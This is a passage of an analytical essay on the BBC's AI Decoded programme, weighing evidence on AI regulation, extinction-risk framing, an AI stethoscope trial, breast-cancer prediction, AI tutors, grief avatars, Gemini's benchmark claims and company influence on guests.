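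Leahy answered with a comparison to the bonds behind the 2008 financial crash. Banks had made them by bundling thousands of home loans, and many of the bonds received top ratings. They were also an innovation, and light regulation helped them spread. When borrowers stopped paying, much of the cost fell on taxpayers and on workers who had never owned the bonds. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who treats innovation as valuable in itself, because it shows that a new product can make money for its sellers while other people carry the risk.

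It is less useful on the question of small firms. After the crash, American banks complained that the new rules were hardest on smaller banks, and Congress relaxed the rules for small and medium-sized banks in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, which benefited from the change, collapsed in March 2023. Both sides can use this history, because the burden on smaller firms was real enough to change the law, but exempting them also left a dangerous bank under looser rules.

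AI law can avoid some of the problem because very few companies can afford to train the largest models. The EU AI Act places its strictest model duties on those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it sets lower maximum fines for small firms. But a small firm can still build a product on another company's model, for example to sort job applications, and must then follow the Act's rules for that use. The objection is therefore weak against rules for models like Mythos but much stronger against rules for everyday uses.

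### What became of the laws

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties start in stages, and several have been delayed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards were not ready and partly to reduce costs for business. In May 2026 governments and the Parliament agreed on new dates.

| Duties under the EU AI Act | Original start | Current start |
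|---|---|---|
| Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged, with a short grace period for marking by older systems |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

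The duties that were not delayed include those closest to the programme's discussions, on powerful models and deepfakes. The delay mostly affects everyday uses, where the objection about small firms is strongest. Because of the delay, job applicants whom an AI system wrongly rejects will not have the Act's protection until four years after the December 2023 edition.

California's election deepfake laws did worse. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them in September 2024, the month of the programme's deepfakes edition. The first required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and the second let people sue over such content in the months around a vote. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an imitation of Harris's voice, challenged both in court, and X later joined the challenge to the first. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the second law within weeks. In August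 2025 he struck down both, the first because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post and the second because it violated freedom of speech.

These rulings weaken the argument that lawmakers should act before they have a perfect law. Legislators can improve an imperfect law that survives, as they did with the EU AI Act, but a law that a court strikes down protects nobody. Free speech is a particular difficulty in the United States, where judges are very reluctant to let the state decide which political claims are deceptive. Rules about how companies test models or record the origin of media would probably stand a better chance in court than rules about what people may publish.

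### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

People who share Hare's priorities often also complain that warnings like Leahy's draw attention away from harms happening now. *Nature* made this point in a June 2023 editorial, which urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, published in 2024, replies to the editorial by arguing that a sufficiently large disaster deserves serious attention even if it is unlikely. Both sides could be right if the risk deserves attention but gets too much of it.

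Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter, and those in the third rated all three.

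Headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than extinction.

The second experiment is the exception, because after reading about extinction, participants rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction argument predicts. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The third, larger experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, well within the range of chance. Its figures make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely, so any distraction of this kind is probably small.

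The experiments measured what people thought soon after reading five short items. Months of alarming coverage could have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the critics' main worry is often about institutions, because a government has limited money, staff and parliamentary time even if its citizens can worry about two things at once. The experiments do not test whether extinction warnings change what ministers fund or regulators investigate.

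Some evidence also suggests that such warnings fail to produce the action they call for. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction has not led to lasting public action. They report that, in tests with 1,063 people, concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for campaigning organisations, so they know the practical problem but also have a professional interest in the choice of message. If they are right, Leahy would gain more support for rules by talking about the dangers Hare describes than about the ones he usually raises.

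A weekly programme faces this problem with its airtime, because half an hour on extinction leaves less time for something else. Each subject has had four of the known editions of AI Decoded, so neither has visibly crowded out the other.

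## AI as a useful tool: medicine, schools and demonstrations

Eight of the 26 known editions are about medicine, work, education and new products, as many as are about extinction and misuse combined. The hopeful view in these editions is that AI can find disease before a doctor would, give every pupil the individual help that only wealthy families can buy, and do some work that people cannot. On this view, refusing to use AI also does harm, for example to a patient whose heart failure nobody notices in time, and the public should learn to use it, which is close to Christian Fraser's stated aim for the programme. Researchers can already test many of these claims on real patients and pupils, which they cannot do with predictions about superintelligence.

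### The AI stethoscope

AI Decoded presented an AI stethoscope as good news in January 2024 and devoted an edition to it on 20 September 2025. A doctor holds the device against the patient's chest for 15 seconds while it records the heart's sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms then give separate yes or no answers on whether the patient has a heart that pumps too weakly, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, or diseased valves.

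The stethoscope is a product of the American company Eko Health. NHS doctors and researchers at Imperial College London ran a trial of it, known as TRICORDER, but the description of the September edition, BBC's *Does AI Make Doctors Better?*, credits them with developing the device. O'Hare's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics* described it as commercially available when Imperial announced the trial.

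In January 2024 the researchers were still assigning GP surgeries to the trial. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) report in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* that they randomly divided 205 British surgeries into two groups. Ninety-six, with about 702,000 registered patients, received stethoscopes and training, and 109, with about 851,000, carried on as usual. The main measure was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses.

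After 12 months the stethoscopes had made no detectable difference. The rate was 6 per cent lower in the surgeries that had them, which could be due to chance, and the margin of error allows for an increase of at most about 2 per cent. Those surgeries also did not diagnose more patients before they needed hospital treatment.

The main reason is that doctors hardly used the device. The 972 clinicians who tried it made 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each. That is fewer than two examinations for every 100 registered patients, so even an excellent stethoscope could barely have changed the total. After 12 months, 70 per cent of the surgeries had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Mihir Kelshiker, who co-led the study, said that the device added steps to appointments and did not work well with electronic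 patient records.

Two sources reported more flattering figures for patients whom doctors examined with the stethoscope. These patients were "nearly twice" as likely as others to be diagnosed with heart failure according to Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, and 2.3 times as likely according to the manufacturer's press release, Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026). But GPs chose whom to examine, and they had good reason to pick people who were breathless or had swollen legs, who are more likely to have heart failure anyway. Blood tests or scans also showed that two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure did not have it.

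The AI stethoscope may do better where staff use it routinely. In a trial of 1,195 women in Nigeria, it roughly doubled the odds of finding heart weakness related to pregnancy, according to *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*. The true effect could be anything from a very small increase to a fourfold one.

The full TRICORDER results came out four months after the September edition, so the programme could not have reported them. However, the TRICORDER protocol (2025), published that May, gave it grounds for caution by describing the stethoscope's effectiveness as "unproven but potentially transformative". The BBC's description conveys the potential but not the lack of proof.

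Other AI tools for GPs have a similar record. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, found ten studies of such tools in everyday use, published by the end of 2025. Some of the tools found more disease, but only two trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit. There were practical problems too, as in an Australian test of software that looks for glaucoma, an eye disease, where staff obtained usable images from only 277 of 414 people.

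One way round the problem is to add AI to a test that doctors already do. In September 2026 Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust announced a trial of software that reads routine electrocardiograms (*AI tool that can spot heart disease in less than 2 seconds*, 2026).

### Predicting breast cancer

MIRAI, an AI model, uses an ordinary mammogram to estimate a woman's chance of developing breast cancer within five years. There is strong evidence that its estimates are accurate, but the evidence does not yet show that using it saves lives. Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had breast cancer, discussed MIRAI in the BBC's *The AI cancer revolution* (2026).

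Barzilay explained that when doctors look back at a patient's earlier scans, they often find signs that were too ambiguous to justify a biopsy. A model trained on many scans with known outcomes can detect changes in texture and shade that the human eye misses. Some of what looks like prediction is therefore very early detection of a disease that has already begun.

Fraser told viewers that 48 hospitals in 22 countries had used MIRAI on more than two million mammograms, according to GoTranscript's *How AI Is Changing Cancer Detection and Treatment (Full Transcript)*. These figures show how widely hospitals have adopted the model. Adam Yala, Barzilay and colleagues tested its accuracy in a study published in 2022, using 128,793 mammograms from seven hospitals in five countries. When comparing two women, the model gave the higher risk to the one who developed cancer sooner in 75 to 84 per cent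 of cases, depending on the hospital, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Stephanie Hare asked Barzilay whether countries should first agree on a starting age for screening. Barzilay replied that screening in Israel starts at 50, although a quarter of breast cancers there occur earlier. She imagined giving every woman a scan at 40, after which perhaps 97 per cent could wait until 50 and the other 3 per cent would have closer checks. This would cost much less than screening all women throughout their forties.

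But MIRAI's forecast covers only five years, not ten. In an earlier test in Boston, the model's high-risk group included about 42 per cent of the women who developed cancer within five years, compared with 23 per cent for a standard method based mainly on family and medical history. Most of the cancers still occurred in women outside the group. Both tests used old scans, so to find out whether Barzilay's plan would save lives, researchers would have to screen women that way and follow them for years.

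Marc Cieslak asked Barzilay about another of her models, which forecasts how common each circulating flu strain will be in six months, to help the World Health Organization choose strains for the vaccine. She volunteered that it could not have prevented the vaccine's poor match that winter, because the strain that came to dominate had not been among the candidates. Cieslak asked whether this showed a wider weakness in predicting new strains, and she agreed that there was little data on them.

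In the same edition, a viewer asked whether governments should make schools teach AI. Hare was wary because some governments use AI for disinformation themselves, and preferred pressure from parents, teachers and students.

### Shakespeare does the homework

In the education edition of 7 June 2025, Hare's film began with an AI avatar of Shakespeare made by 2wai. The company's chief technology officer, Jonathan Knapper, played a pupil whose homework was to write his own sonnet, and the avatar wrote it for him. Ten minutes later the panel discussed students who get AI to do their assignments, but nobody mentioned that the film had shown an example.

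Knapper's case for the product was that pupils already use ChatGPT for homework and their teachers cannot see what they ask. 2wai sends the transcripts to the school, so a teacher can find out the next day, rather than in the exam, that a class has not understood *Romeo and Juliet*. Hare added that rich families have always been able to pay for tutors, and that she was "all for" a tool that gave any student the same boost, provided it did not replace teaching.

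How much students learn with an AI tutor depends heavily on its design. Mairead Pratschke, the professor on the panel, described a Harvard physics course where a tutor modelled on the teacher's methods improved both engagement and results. Gregory Kestin and colleagues published that experiment in 2025 and found that students learned more with the tutor than in a well-taught class, and in less time. But when Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish secondary school students an ordinary chatbot for maths practice and then took it away for an exam, the students scored 17 per cent lower than classmates who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The avatar in the film behaved more like the ordinary chatbot.

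Pratschke advised teachers not to bother with software that claims to detect AI-written text, because it wrongly flags students' own work, especially that of students whose first language is not English. She had good evidence. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly labelled 61 per cent of them as AI-written. Her advice is now somewhat too sweeping. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found in 2025 that the best commercial detector almost never flagged longer passages of human writing, although an open-source detector in the same test often wrongly flagged human writing.

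Hare's complaint about library closures was well founded. A 2024 BBC analysis found that councils had closed more than 180 libraries, or handed them to volunteers, since 2016. She said the avatar was like a Ferrari when children needed basics, and Gary Shoefield of 2wai accepted the comparison. He said the company was making the best product it could and that governments should make it cheap or free. He also said schools would find it very affordable, but he gave no price and the presenter did not ask for one.

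### The same company and the dead

By the edition of 29 November 2025, 2wai was known for an advertisement in which a boy grows up talking to an avatar of his dead grandmother. BBC News asked whether this was comforting or dystopian. In *If you could speak to your dead grandmother forever, would you?*, 2wai's chief executive, Mason Geyser, told Baxter that the company had made the advertisement controversial on purpose to spark an online debate. Calum Worthy, the co-founder who had appeared on the June panel, suggested the approach. Geyser also said he would not want the kind of relationship the boy has with the avatar.

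Geyser plans to charge for 2wai's avatars by use and promises never to delete one because someone has stopped paying. The promise removes one cruel possibility, but charging by use means that 2wai earns more when bereaved people talk to its avatars for longer. Jennifer Kim Penberthy, a clinical psychologist whom Baxter interviewed, thought an avatar might help as a bridge out of immediate grief but would be unhealthy as a replacement for the person. 2wai's pricing gives it little financial reason to encourage the first use over the second.

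### Did Gemini beat humans 90 per cent of the time?

In December 2023 viewers heard that Gemini, Google's new large language model, beat humans 90 per cent of the time. This misstated its score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. The test has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, in 57 subjects from school mathematics to law and medicine. Gemini Ultra, the largest version, answered 90.0 per cent of the questions correctly.

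Google compared this with 89.8 per cent for human experts, a lead of 0.2 percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated the expert figure, partly from the marks of top candidates in the real exams that supplied some of the questions. No panel of experts had sat the whole test. Ordinary people recruited online scored about 35 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

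The lead also depended on how Google ran the test. Gemini worked through each question 32 times and gave the most common answer if enough attempts agreed. With the more usual method, in which a model sees five sample questions and answers once, it scored 83.7 per cent, below both the expert estimate and the 86.4 per cent OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Aryo Gema and colleagues later estimated that about 6 per cent of the questions contained errors, which makes a lead of 0.2 points meaningless.

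An accurate report would have been that Gemini did about as well as experts on a broad multiple-choice exam. This was remarkable in 2023, and models have improved greatly since. But a high mark did not show that Gemini could do an expert's job, which seldom consists of answering multiple-choice questions.

A Google demonstration video that week seemed to show Gemini talking aloud with someone about drawings and objects as they appeared. Google later confirmed that it had made the video using still images and typed prompts.

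### Company guests and their critics

A programme about AI would be hard to make without the companies that build the technology, because they have the newest systems and the people who understand them. But relying on these companies is risky, because they also choose what to show. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen documented the problem in a 2018 study for the Reuters Institute, which covered 760 articles from six British news outlets, including the BBC. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities.

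Those figures predate ChatGPT, but later findings are similar. In a 2023 review of studies from several countries, Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues concluded that business voices and economic themes tended to dominate coverage of AI. Guillaume Dandurand, Fenwick McKelvey and Jonathan Roberge found that Canadian newspapers had given plenty of space to AI's promoters and little to its critics. All this research mainly concerns the press, so it is only a rough guide to a television panel.

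AI Decoded has a mixed record in its coverage of AI companies. Of the 25 summaries on TheTVDB, five centre on one company's product, laboratory or chief executive. One of the five, on Google's changes to its search engine, gives most of its space to critics who accuse the company of damaging the web. In another, the programme paired Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with Madhumita Murgia, the AI editor of the *Financial Times*, to discuss whether the AI boom was a bubble.

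Priya Lakhani, a regular panellist, runs an AI education firm, which gives her a continuing conflict of interest. She was not on the panel for the education edition, where the conflict would have mattered most. Her business experience is useful when the subject is how companies adopt AI, as long as the programme tells viewers what she sells. It needs someone else to judge the evidence on whether schools should buy software like her firm's.

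In the education edition, the presenter did say that Worthy and Shoefield worked for 2wai, and Hare and Pratschke challenged them on cost and safety. But the presenter mostly invited Worthy and Shoefield to promote the product, for example by asking what they planned to make next. When asked about feedback, Shoefield said that pupils in a classroom test by the telecoms company BT, 2wai's commercial partner, were more engaged than BT had ever seen, and nobody asked whether the pupils had learned anything.
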